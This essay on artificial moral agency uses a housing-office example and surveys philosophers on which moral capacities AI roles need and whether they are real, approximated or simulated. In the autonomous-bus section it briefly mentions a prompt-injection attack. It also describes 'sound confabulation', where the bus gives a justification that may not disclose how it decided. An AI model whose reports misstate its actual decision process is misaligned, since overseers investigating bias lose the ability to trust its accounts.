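# Why artificial moral behaviour matters even if AI systems lack moral agency: simulated, approximated and real moral capacities

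## What moral agency is and what remains to decide if machines lack it

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard case. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a machine could be a moral agent, and many deny that any existing AI system is one. Hospitals, courts, banks and public offices already use these systems to sort cases, advise on morally important decisions and sometimes make those decisions. Determining whether the systems are moral agents would not settle whether institutions should use them in these ways.

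Suppose a city housing office has forty emergency flats and nine hundred applications. An AI system ranks the applications by need, and the office offers flats from the top of the list. The director and the senior caseworker both think the system is not a moral agent. It does not care about the families, and nobody could sensibly blame it for a bad ranking. The caseworker concludes that the system should not decide the order, because a decision about who spends the winter in a car belongs to somebody who can grasp what that would be like. The director does not think this follows, because the office's previous points formula was not a moral agent either, and tired caseworkers were not obviously fairer than the formula. They agree that the system lacks moral agency but disagree about whether that rules out letting it decide the order.

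The office in this example is the delegator, the person or body that hands a decision to an AI system. The families are the decision subjects, the people the decision affects.

### Agents, patients and responsibility

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose interests count for their own sake. A being has phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, if there is something it is like to be that being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* ties moral responsibility to voluntary actions whose outcomes matter morally, so that praise or blame would be appropriate. For example, a person deserves praise for pulling a drowning stranger from the water and may deserve blame for refusing to help.

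All of these come together in a healthy adult, but they are separate properties, as a four-year-old shows. She has felt experience, and others can certainly wrong her. She can apparently also do wrong, since a parent who tells her that hitting her brother was wrong normally means it. Yet hardly anyone would hold her fully responsible. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) uses cases like this to distinguish agents whose actions can be right or wrong from those who can also properly be blamed for them. The distinction applies to adults too. A man forced to steal a colleague's dog has still done something wrong, though he is not to blame for it. A critic might say that the child is just slightly responsible. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but being open to judgements of right and wrong does not.

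Causing harm is not enough to make something a moral agent. A storm can knock a person over and leave the same bruises as a shove, but it has wronged nobody. It is neither a moral agent nor a moral patient.

Companies are a harder case. People blame them, courts make them pay, and some philosophers count them as group agents that can bear moral responsibility. Few would say that a company has felt experience, or that closing it down wrongs the company itself as well as its staff and creditors. If a company is a moral agent, then moral agency requires neither felt experience nor being a moral patient. The more common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient, though Semler finds no obvious reason why this must be so. Companies may be a better guide than children for thinking about machines, because they give us reason not to infer any one of these properties from another.

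### The dispute over machines

On what philosophers call the standard view, a moral agent needs a mind of a certain kind. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, a paper of 2006, sets out five conditions for an action that is open to moral evaluation:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, which include beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. Something outward and bodily happens.
3. The internal states cause it.
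4. It has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson grants that computers meet the last four conditions, since a computer's internal states cause outward events, which can include switching off somebody's life support. But for Johnson they fail the first condition, and the argument for this rests mainly on the intending to act. If John and Jack have the same beliefs about Mary, the same desire to stop her and a gun within reach, but only John shoots, the difference is John's intending to act, which Johnson says comes from John's freedom.

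Defenders of machine agency point out that some computer systems are also unpredictable, even to their programmers. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether a machine's indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the relevant way. That would leave the question open, yet Johnson concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, add that the argument seems to assume a contested theory of free will, on which human choices are not determined. If that theory is false, the argument casts doubt on human moral agency too.

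Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, which a person drugged by someone else into uncontrollable rage cannot do, and must know right from wrong. For Himma, this knowledge involves understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, spotting the facts that make one rule relevant and another not, and applying the rules correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks all of these requirements presuppose consciousness, even though none explicitly includes it, because praise and censure make sense only towards beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Semler, among others, denies that agency needs consciousness. Himma's reason also bears more directly on blame than on the abilities listed. The housing office needs a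 system that can spot which facts in a letter make a rule relevant, and it seems one could test for that ability without first settling whether the system can feel ashamed.

On the functionalist view, a moral agent does not need a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for being an agent: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Interactivity means that the thing responds to its surroundings by changing its state. Autonomy, in their sense, means only that it can also change its state without an external stimulus. Adaptability means that it can learn, by changing the rules that govern how its state changes. An agent that meets these criteria is a moral agent if it can do things that cause moral good or evil. It does not need beliefs, feelings or free will, and Floridi and Sanders speak of "mind-less morality".

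Whether something meets the criteria depends on what the observer takes into account, called the level of abstraction. One example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses using matchboxes, one for each position on the board, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, adds beads of that colour after a win and removes one after a loss. Someone who watches one game sees a machine that responds and makes its own moves but does not learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so it meets all three criteria. Someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions sees only a fixed routine for moving beads, and at that level the machine no longer counts as adaptable.

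Critics have objected to this dependence on viewpoint. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare the user's view of a system with the designer's. They point out that the designer can see when a fixed table that the system cannot alter controls its behaviour, and conclude that such a system is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Semler objects more generally that anyone who changes the meaning of "moral agent" so that software fits should explain why the old concept needed changing. In practice, the standard is also so low that a spam filter that learns its owner's preferences might meet it, so a housing office learns very little from hearing that its system does too.

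The two camps are closer in practice than they sound. Floridi and Sanders would re-engineer software that causes harm rather than blame it. Johnson denies that computers are moral agents but still calls them moral entities, because people design them to behave in certain ways and that behaviour makes a moral difference. Neither position gives the director or the caseworker a reason to stop examining the ranking. Their main disagreement is about the people behind the machine. Johnson insists that designer and user act together with it, while Floridi and Sanders allow that sometimes no human being or group of human beings is the source of an evil.

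### Asking about inclusion instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has stalled. Most people who require consciousness, they say, want it because they think it is needed for something else, such as rational choice, moral competence or responsibility. But each of these can be understood as a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in certain ways to certain situations, and a machine might have that disposition without being conscious. Nobody observes another person's mind directly, and people attribute beliefs and intentions to one another based on what they see and hear. In 2010 the philosopher Linda Johansson proposed treating machines the same way, so that a machine showing the usual signs of such states would count, in practice, as if it had them. Anyone who accepts this can keep a demanding definition of moral agency and still treat a machine as an agent, so the dispute over the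 definition matters much less in practice.

They also doubt that the participants are discussing the same thing. Some assume that one must be a moral agent to be responsible, while others assume the reverse, and the literature now contains many intermediate notions like "quasi-responsibility", "surrogate agency" and "virtual" moral agency. Semler's survey supports this doubt by showing that philosophers have used "moral agent" for beings that have obligations, beings that deserve praise and blame, and beings that are merely competent in moral matters, as well as for several other things.

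Behdadi and Munthe propose asking how far people should include artificial systems in practices that normally assume every participant is a moral agent, such as sharing a task for which the participants answer to one another. This question would replace the debate over what the conditions for moral agency are and whether machines meet them. Among the existing attempts they mention, Sven Nyholm treats a machine and the people working with it as sharing agency, and John Sullins compares robots to dogs that people breed and train for particular jobs. For systems that learn a great deal on their own, Behdadi and Munthe suggest that children, to whom adults gradually extend responsibility, may be a better comparison. How far to go would depend on the value of the task, the harm the system might do, and how including it would affect relations among people. Behdadi's later thesis, *Nonhuman Moral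 Agency* (2023), extends the approach to animals and describes it as a change from an "is" question to an "ought" question.

They acknowledge but do not resolve a difficulty they call the demarcation problem. A criterion strict enough to exclude machines from a practice may also exclude some humans who belong in it, and one loose enough to include all those humans may also admit machines that do not belong.

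Semler raises a more basic objection, arguing that nobody can decide whether something belongs in the moral community without looking at what it is. People have recently begun to keep pigs as pets and to think better of them, but both changes are explained by pigs' intelligence and ability to learn. A caller who warms to a voice on the telephone loses that feeling on learning that it was a recording. If relationships alone decided who belongs, companies could gain moral standing for their products by giving them charming faces.

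The objection is right that we have to consider a system's capacities, but we can do so without settling whether it is a moral agent. To decide whether the ranking system may sort applications, the office has to know whether the system can recognise that a letter about "trouble at home" describes violence, but not whether it has free will. Moral agency combines many capacities, and a given role may call for only some of them. Semler similarly argues that even sceptics who deny that machines can ever be moral agents should care which morally relevant capacities a system has or imitates, because the right uses for it depend partly on that.

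### Three questions that the verdict seems to answer

Someone who objects to deploying an AI system because "it is not a moral agent" may be making a claim about how good its decisions will be, whether using it is permissible, or who is responsible for what it does. These claims require different evidence.

Moral agents can make bad decisions, as corrupt officials do, and it is not clear that good decisions require moral agency. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, quoted by Behdadi and Munthe, hold that a machine could do the right thing in an ethical dilemma, and cite an acceptable principle for it, without being responsible for anything. The lack of agency may still be a warning, because a system with no grasp of why domestic violence matters might handle ordinary letters well and the strange one badly. That is a reason to test it on strange letters, which it may turn out to handle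 well.

Even an excellent ranking might be wrong to use, perhaps because the office owes each family a hearing from a person. Semler defends the broader claim that handing moral decisions to current AI systems is wrong however reliable their outputs are. Conversely, a ranking with known faults may be permissible to use if the only alternative is a delay that leaves everyone outdoors until spring.

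If an AI system is not a moral agent, it cannot be blamed for harm, but people still can be. Johnson describes a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, yet their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson extends this to programs that learn, arguing that designers or users who cannot foresee what such a program will do are responsible for the risk they impose on other people. Other writers think there will be some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, a "responsibility gap".

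The caseworker might mean several things. One possible worry is that the system misreads letters from people who write poor English, and checking it against old files with known outcomes would help settle that. Another is that families deserve a human judge, which old files can't help settle. The caseworker might also fear that everyone will blame the software after a disaster, which the office can address before it signs the contract.

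This suggests an order of work for anyone delegating a decision to a machine. The first step is to establish what the role requires, in this case what whoever ranks these families must be able to notice, weigh and explain. The second is to ask whether the system really has each of those abilities, approximates it by having part of it or having it over a narrower range of cases, or simulates it by producing the usual results without what the ability consists in. The answers indicate where failures are likely, and so where to test the system's reliability. If the system passes those tests, the next question is whether reliable behaviour is enough, since some roles may also demand, for instance, feeling, a relationship, or a judge who stands on equal terms with the person judged. The last steps are to consider how delegation affects the people who hand the decision over and to choose who will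 answer for the result. Someone who believes that machines can be moral agents can follow the same steps, and would probably differ from the sceptic only towards the end, over whether good behaviour suffices and who is to blame when it fails.

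## Working out which moral capacities a role calls for

The housing office might describe the ranking job as putting applications in order of need, but that description is not enough to choose a system or a person for the job. Someone has to decide which facts count towards need, what to do about a form with a missing page, how to order two families with equal claims, and when a case is urgent enough to go straight to the top. A moral capacity is an ability that moral conduct draws on. To work out which moral capacities the role calls for, the director can ask what a good caseworker draws on in making each of these choices.

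Some of the work in a role calls for no moral capacities. A clerk who removes duplicate applications only has to be careful, even though a mistake could stop a family from getting a flat. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and somebody must train it to be safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing. The operator sees the estimate and decides what to do.

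Eight capacities cover most of what good holders of such roles do. Ranking applications uses nearly all of them, as does reminding a patient to take medicine, while Corti's task uses few:

| Capacity | Ranking housing applications | Reminding a patient to take medicine | Estimating heart-attack risk on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing morally relevant facts | "Trouble at home" may mean violence | The patient seems confused today | Left to the operator |
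| Applying moral concepts | Does a friend's sofa count as a home? | Is this refusal a free choice? | Left to the operator |
| Weighing considerations | A sick child against a longer wait | Health against the right to refuse | Left to whoever sets the alarm level |
| Giving reasons | To families who get no offer | To the patient and the nurse | To the operator, briefly |
| Changing course when corrected | After a successful appeal | After a nurse reports that it nags | After a run of false alarms |
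| Understanding feelings | Shame may keep a letter vague | Fear may lie behind a refusal | Left to the operator |
| Sharing feelings | Not for the ranking itself | Perhaps, if the patient is lonely | No |
| Being answerable | Someone at the office | Someone at the care provider | The operator |

Even Corti's task involves trading one harm against another. A sensitive alarm sends ambulances to people who don't need them, and a less sensitive one misses heart attacks. The person who sets the sensitivity needs the capacity to weigh these harms, but the software doesn't.

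A role can call for understanding feelings without sharing them, so the two capacities are separate. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, suggests that a robot without empathy could use a database of human needs and the behaviour that signals them to infer what people grasp through feeling. That might be enough to recognise fear in a letter.

Being answerable is a responsibility rather than a skill. Whoever is answerable has to justify the decision and take the consequences if it was wrong. If the system cannot do this, the delegator has to name a person who will.

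### Grading what a machine can do

Moor sorts machines into four kinds. An ethical impact agent affects people for good or ill, as a digital watch does when it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine has no notion of honesty, but it pays out the right sum because its programmers made it do so. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about things). No existing machine has a good claim to be a full ethical agent.

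When Moor wrote in 2009, sophisticated explicit agents existed only in fiction. General-purpose language models are now the best candidates, since the same model can discuss a patient's refusal of treatment and then a disputed will. However, Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI applications as implicit agents, because their good behaviour comes from built-in safety limits rather than reasoning about values. This seems right for a content filter, but less obviously right for a language model that weighs a patient's refusal of treatment against the risk in a case no programmer foresaw.

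Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, deny that any existing machine is ethical in Moor's sense. They compare calling a cash machine honest to a child calling a doll good. They argue that a machine that applies ethical rules is still only following an algorithm towards a goal it did not choose. They add that moral agency requires judgement in every area of life, whereas machines at the time could each handle only one. Language models have weakened that last point. The rest of the argument concerns whether these machines are moral agents, which the housing office doesn't have to settle.

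A more practical difficulty is that Moor's line between implicit and explicit agents seems to depend on how a machine reasons internally, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, therefore propose a test that an observer can apply. A machine is an explicit ethical agent in a given choice if two things hold:

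1. Some account of which options are ethical partly predicts what the machine does, and predicts it better than any other known account.
2. Nobody can guarantee that the machine will always pick one of those options.

Their example is a robot floor cleaner in a house with stairs and a toddler. If the manufacturer can prove that the robot will never push the child down the stairs, the robot is an implicit agent, however clever it is in other ways. If the manufacturer can show only that the robot considers the consequences and generally avoids such harm, it may be an explicit agent.

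The observer's test classifies some machines differently. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* counts as explicit a simple self-driving car that swerves into the lane with the fewest pedestrians when a crash is unavoidable. If the car always does this, its maker can guarantee the behaviour, so the car seems to be implicit on the observer's test. The test also suggests what a buyer should ask for. A maker can promise that certain things will never happen with an implicit agent, but can promise at most that an explicit agent will always take certain considerations into account.

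Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote one of the first books on moral machines, rate machines on two scales, autonomy (how much the machine can do without a person) and sensitivity to values. A Yale Scientific report on Wallach's work gives the examples of a hammer, which has neither autonomy nor sensitivity, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. At the lower level, which Wallach and Allen call operational morality, the designers can foresee the options and program suitable responses, as with the cash machine. When situations arise that the designers could not foresee, the machine itself has to assess moral challenges and respond to them. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, calls this functional morality, and a language model that gives advice on unfamiliar cases has at least some of it. The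 top level is full moral agency, which no machine has reached.

A machine can be high on autonomy and low on sensitivity to values, or the reverse. An autopilot flies for hours with hardly any sensitivity to values, while MedEthEx, an experimental program that advises on dilemmas in medical ethics, is sensitive to values but does nothing on its own. This is probably the more useful grading for a delegator, because the delegator controls how much autonomy the machine has. A language model that drafts a ranking for the caseworker to revise is exactly as sensitive to values as the same model sending out offers by itself, and the office decides which of these it does.

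### Whether safe machines are enough

A high grade alone is not a reason to hand over a decision. Moor points out that a woman could justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot were competent to choose it for her. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins go further and question whether anyone should build machines with moral capacities at all. They reject every reason that enthusiasts usually give, and three of these reasons bear on what a role requires.

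One argument for building moral machines is that they are inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will work there, but reply that nobody has to give them a moral role, and that without one a hospital robot needs moral reasoning no more than a microwave does.

Another argument for giving robots moral reasoning is that it will stop them from hurting people. But engineers have long dealt with dangerous machines in other ways, such as putting guards on lawnmowers, fitting sensors to lift doors, and keeping power tools away from young children.

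The third is that complex machines need moral reasoning because they are so unpredictable. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes moves its designers cannot predict, but this harms nobody because it only plays Go. So van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where unpredictable machines operate. They also want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

Formosa and Ryan accept much of this. They agree that a toaster needs no moral capacities even though it can burn someone, and that Corti can leave the decision to the operator. But they describe three kinds of case in which they think safety is not enough. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm won't pull someone out of a river. A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to put one patient's safety before another's. And a robot designed only for safety would press a patient to take every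 pill, ignoring the patient's right to refuse. They argue that the machine may need to make moral judgements in such cases if passing them to a human would be impossible, too slow (as for a self-driving car in an emergency) or otherwise inappropriate.

These cases show that somebody must make a moral choice, but people can sometimes make it in advance instead of leaving it to the machine. A hospital could set its triage priorities and have the robot apply them, much as the housing office once applied its points formula. On Moor's grading, that robot might be only an implicit agent. The case for giving the machine moral capacities is strong only where the relevant facts vary too much for people to settle the answer beforehand. Sison and Redín make the related point that driverless cars face these emergencies only because people decided to release them onto the roads, and people could decide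 otherwise.

Restricting the context also has drawbacks. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a box where nobody can get hit. To envelop an AI system, people have to know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For self-driving cars, this might mean special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would still be exposed to human drivers, who may be more dangerous, and that an animal or a broken-down car could still cause an emergency inside the zones.

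Both sides assume that somebody knows what the machine is for, but users of a general-purpose language model partly decide that for themselves. Suppose the housing office installs a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, and one night an applicant types that her husband has found her new address. The office never gave the chatbot a moral role, but it matters a great deal whether the reply contains an emergency number or the opening hours. The microwave comparison fails here, and Formosa and Ryan's point about harm through inaction applies.

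The office could still follow van Wynsberghe and Robbins by replacing the text box with a menu of six questions. That would probably work, but the office would then have little reason to buy a language model. If the text box stays, the office cannot envelop the system in Robbins's sense, because the inputs include anything a person might type.

Formosa and Ryan's position also needs adjusting. They expected single-domain moral machines to arrive before general-purpose ones, and they recommend deciding context by context where such machines are appropriate. A delegator can't do that for contexts that users invent, but can list the capacities needed for every foreseeable use of the system, including uses the contract doesn't mention. Any system that accepts free text from people in difficulty probably needs at least to detect when a conversation has become serious and direct the person to someone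 who can help.

### An autonomous bus

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) lists requirements for language models. Brophy assumes that they are not moral agents and asks only whether their behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. The main example is a hypothetical driverless city bus in which a language model makes the decisions, using cameras, facial recognition and software that analyses passengers' behaviour. There are five scenarios: a disabled passenger needs extra time to board, a fight may be breaking out, someone seems to be selling drugs or stealing, the brakes fail, and an attacker tries to take control through prompt injection, feeding the model text that tricks it into following the attacker's instructions.

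Brophy's ten criteria make different demands on the bus, and a transport authority could check some of them before the bus carries anyone:

| Criterion | What it demands of the bus | What checks before deployment can show |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance: acting within the range people find defensible | Protecting a passenger under attack | A panel can score responses to staged incidents |
| Context sensitivity | Telling a playful push from a menacing one | The same, if the tests use realistic footage |
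| Normative integrity: holding to the same values throughout | Reporting theft without racial profiling | Staged incidents can differ only in the passenger's race |
| Metaethical awareness: recognising reasonable disagreement and its own limits | Acknowledging doubt in contested cases | Testers can pose ambiguous cases |
| Systemic resilience | Keeping to safe conduct under attack | Resistance to known attacks, but not to new ones |
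| Trustworthiness | Giving passengers good grounds to rely on it | Little, since this also needs evidence from real use |
| Corrigibility | Improving after correction | Engineers can correct a fault and retest |
| Partial transparency | Giving a usable account of an incident | Whether the account is clear, but hardly whether it is true |
| Functional autonomy | Lowering the ramp or calling the police without help | Trial runs can count how often staff step in |
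| Moral imagination | Seeing that a wife is in danger where custom excuses her husband | Only expert opinion on invented cases |

The ten are not all capacities. Trustworthiness results from doing well on the others, and functional autonomy depends partly on what the operator permits.

Brophy put the scenarios to ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found its answers impressive. But a written scenario already includes many of the facts that the model would otherwise have to notice, such as that there is a passenger in a wheelchair or that the two boys pushing each other are friends. A bus would have to work these out from its cameras on a crowded evening, and a model might reason well about a written description of a fight that the bus would never have recognised as a fight. Testing for the first capacity in the list, noticing morally relevant facts, requires material in which nobody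 has picked out the facts beforehand.

The brake failure raises a problem about giving reasons. The bus can swerve left into five jaywalking students or right into a woman with a baby. In Brophy's illustration, the bus later reports that there were five people on the left and two on the right, and that its priority was to minimise casualties. Brophy calls such a report a "sound confabulation", a good justification for the decision that may not describe how the bus made it. Brophy defends relying on these reports partly by arguing that people also often decide first and find their reasons afterwards.

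That may be a fair comparison, but it shows that "giving reasons" covers two abilities: justifying a decision and disclosing what led to it. Someone who wants to know whether the decision was defensible may need only the justification. An investigator who suspects that the bus reports Black passengers more often needs the disclosure, and a fluent justification could hinder the investigation. The authority should write down which ability the role calls for.

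### Asking for too much or too little

A capacity should be on the list for a role only if some decision would go differently without it, or if the role calls for it for its own sake. The housing caseworker might insist that whoever ranks the applications must feel something for the families. That may be right in an interview, but the ranking is done from files, and it is hard to say which application would move up or down because the ranker felt sorry. Some of Brophy's criteria also do badly on this test. In the crime scenario, metaethical awareness amounts to the bus having learned a statistical picture of what crime means, which has little to do with recognising moral disagreement.

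If the office asks for more moral capacities than the role needs, it may reject a system that would have helped. It may also encourage a supplier to fake the missing capacity. Adding a sympathetic sentence to each refusal doesn't give a ranking system any more feeling. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that even calling a robot "moral" could lead people to believe that it cares about them.

The opposite error, overlooking a capacity that the role needs, is harder to spot because good people use many capacities without being asked. A bus driver's contract may mention only the route, the fares and the timetable. But drivers also wait for someone who is running, let a nervous passenger off nearer home at midnight, and wonder why a small child has ridden to the end of the line alone. A system could meet every term of the contract and do none of this.

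Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a car with a breathalyser that stops the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to escape from her violent partner, and the car won't start. They use the case to argue that the right answer is often too unclear to build into a machine. Formosa and Ryan reply that a simple lock is hardly better, since it cannot respond to her situation at all. Without the lock, the driver could judge that this was an emergency and break the rule. The lock took that judgement away, and its designers may never have listed it as part of what a driver does.

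Stenseke, in a doctoral thesis on moral machines, argues for developing them from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate. For the housing office, this could mean observing a caseworker for two weeks, noting every departure from the written procedure, and then reading old appeals to find cases where following the procedure led to a bad outcome. Labour disputes provide similar evidence. When staff "work to rule", doing only what their contracts require, the service usually gets worse, and the complaints that follow are a fair guide to what staff had been doing beyond their contracts.

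The director of the housing office might find that the caseworker phones people whose forms are incomplete, because families in the worst trouble often don't finish them. A ranking system could match the caseworker's judgment on every complete application and still put those families at the bottom of the list.

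## Telling real, approximated and simulated capacities apart

Suppose the housing office tries a language model that seems to have most of the capacities on its list. The model picks out letters that hint at violence, discusses sensibly whether a friend's sofa counts as a home, and writes considerate explanations for families who get no offer. The caseworker suspects that all this is imitation, and the director wonders why that would matter if the imitation is good enough.

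An AI system may really have some moral capacities, approximate others and simulate others. It really has a capacity only if it has everything the capacity consists in. It approximates the capacity if it has only part of this, or has it to a lower degree or in fewer cases. It simulates the capacity if it only produces the results the capacity usually produces. Telling these apart therefore requires knowing what each capacity consists in, and philosophers disagree about that.

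### Storms and sums

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched. A simulated calculation, however, is a calculation. When a phone imitates an old desk calculator adding 17 and 25, it does everything that adding involves and gets 42.

Some abilities consist only in getting results. A machine that puts files in date order really sorts them, whatever goes on inside it. Other abilities also require a certain inner organisation. A pupil who copies the answer to a sum from the back of the book hasn't added anything, and will be stuck when the answer isn't there. Still others consist at least partly in felt experience. Acting as if you have toothache, however convincingly, doesn't produce the pain.

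Searle thought that simulating the understanding of a language isn't the same as understanding it, just as a simulated storm isn't a real storm. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those he receives. People outside take him for a fluent speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program, since it too only matches symbols by their shapes. A common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. The two sides disagree about what understanding is, so observing the room more closely won't settle the dispute.

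Functionalists hold that mental capacities consist in how a system's inner states respond to input, affect one another and lead to behaviour. On this view, a machine whose states were organised in the right way would understand. Floridi and Sanders set a lower standard, since their moral agents need no mind. Sceptics about machines usually say something more than organisation is needed, such as feeling, though some accept the functionalist standard and deny that existing machines meet it.

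### How approximation differs from simulation

A student with two years of French can talk haltingly about most things. A waiter may speak it fluently about the menu but be unable to discuss anything else. Both approximate the ability to speak French, the student to a low degree and the waiter over a narrow range. A singer who has learned a French song by sound, without knowing what the words mean, only simulates the ability, but may well sound better than either of them.

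The same can happen with the housing letters. Two systems might each flag 95 out of 100 letters from people fleeing violence. One misses the five letters with the faintest hints. The other has learned only that such letters tend to arrive on the headed paper of the local women's refuge. Their scores are identical until the refuge changes its paper, after which the second system may flag almost nothing. Semler raises a similar worry about software that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. It may rely on correlations that have little to do with ears or claws, so a small distortion in the background can make it mistake a dog for a cat.

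An approximated capacity therefore tends to fail on unusually hard or unfamiliar cases. A simulated one can fail even on an ordinary case if whatever the system relied on has changed. The office can't use a high score on last year's letters to tell which kind it has bought.

A machine that has no felt experience may be unable to approximate it. A person can feel slightly sorry for someone, but a system that feels nothing can't feel sorry to any degree. If a capacity consists in feeling, such a system can only simulate it. The more capacities on the office's list involve feeling, the fewer the system may be able to approximate.

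### Whether moral capacities need felt experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team building a robot meant to be a moral agent. They can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. The robot can remember what it takes in and reason with it, but it would feel no pain if it touched a hot stove. Semler argues that it could still have four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

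People act intentionally when their beliefs, desires and intentions cause their actions in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to be felt. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, yet someone packing a passport for Zurich uses that belief. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without any sensation of wanting. The teacher doesn't feel the fulfilment of sharing knowledge while wanting the marker, so it is hard to see how that fulfilment could be part of the desire, even if it may be the ultimate reason for it.

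But the people in these examples are all conscious. Even if many of their beliefs and desires go unfelt, that doesn't show that a being that had never felt anything could want something for its own sake. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who compares algorithms to "moral zombies" that behave like moral agents but feel nothing, thinks it could not. In *Moral Zombies*, Barrow (2022) summarises her argument that algorithms have no desires of their own and merely do what they are told, and that a being without feeling cannot value anything. Semler relies on the popular view that a desire is whatever combines with belief to produce action. Anyone who accepts this view can use it to answer Véliz, but it is no help to someone who thinks that wanting must ultimately involve enjoying or minding something.

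For Semler, having a moral concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think the reverse, and someone with moral concepts should at least be able to tell a moral rule from a convention. Pain is a difficult case because part of the concept seems to come from having felt it. But people also judge from the outside that a stranger is suffering. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

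The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He holds that nobody fully grasps "morally wrong" without moral emotions, and compares a being without them to a blind woman whose device tells her the colour of everything she touches. She could sort clothes by colour, but would not grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that the woman can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be odd to say she has no concept of red. This seems right for sorting, but she might do worse with a new shade whose effects nobody has described. The moral equivalent would be a new kind of wrong, which people often find upsetting before they can explain what is wrong with it. A system without emotions would need some other way to notice such cases.

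Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and choose the longer route because of it, so that he would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. Semler argues that a being without feelings could do all three, since it could learn from a description, or from signs in a person's brain, that the person is in pain.

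Véliz objects that moral agents "feel the pull" of reasons. If a zombie is pressing on someone's foot and stops when asked, then on Véliz's view, as Barrow explains it, the zombie has merely followed an instruction. Semler answers that people often reason their way to a decision without feeling its force, and that feelings can also mislead them. The example also leaves out how the zombie would behave in other situations, which would help settle the matter. Véliz is right about a zombie that moves only when told to. But a zombie that would also move if it saw the person wince, and would stay put if its weight was stopping the person from sliding off a roof, would be responding to the reason behind the request.

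### What moral understanding consists in

Someone could follow a moral rulebook perfectly without understanding why any of the rules are there. To say what would be missing, Semler borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose a housing clerk gives a caller an applicant's new address, and the caller turns out to be the husband who used to beat her. Giving out the address was wrong because it put her in danger. A colleague who understands this can:

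1. follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
2. explain in their own words why it was wrong;
3. conclude that giving out the address was wrong, on learning that it put her in danger;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case, such as telling a violent father which hostel his teenage son has moved to;
5. give the right explanation, on learning only that giving out the address was wrong;
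6. give the right explanation in the similar case too.

A colleague who had memorised the office's privacy policy might show the abilities that concern the original case, but those that concern the father and son are harder to fake because nobody can memorise every similar case.

These are all abilities to reason and explain, and Semler concludes that none of them requires consciousness. Paulina Sliwa objects that Hills confuses understanding with the ability to put it into words, since people sometimes simply know that something is wrong. Sliwa also thinks that feelings give people a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong, but allows that people can reach moral understanding in other ways. Semler accepts that the robot's understanding might be less rich, but denies that this would make it too poor for moral agency.

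Another objection is based on psychopaths, who are often good at working out what others feel but don't share those feelings. Elisa Aaltola takes this as evidence that moral agents need to share feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their trouble may come from other deficits in how they govern themselves.

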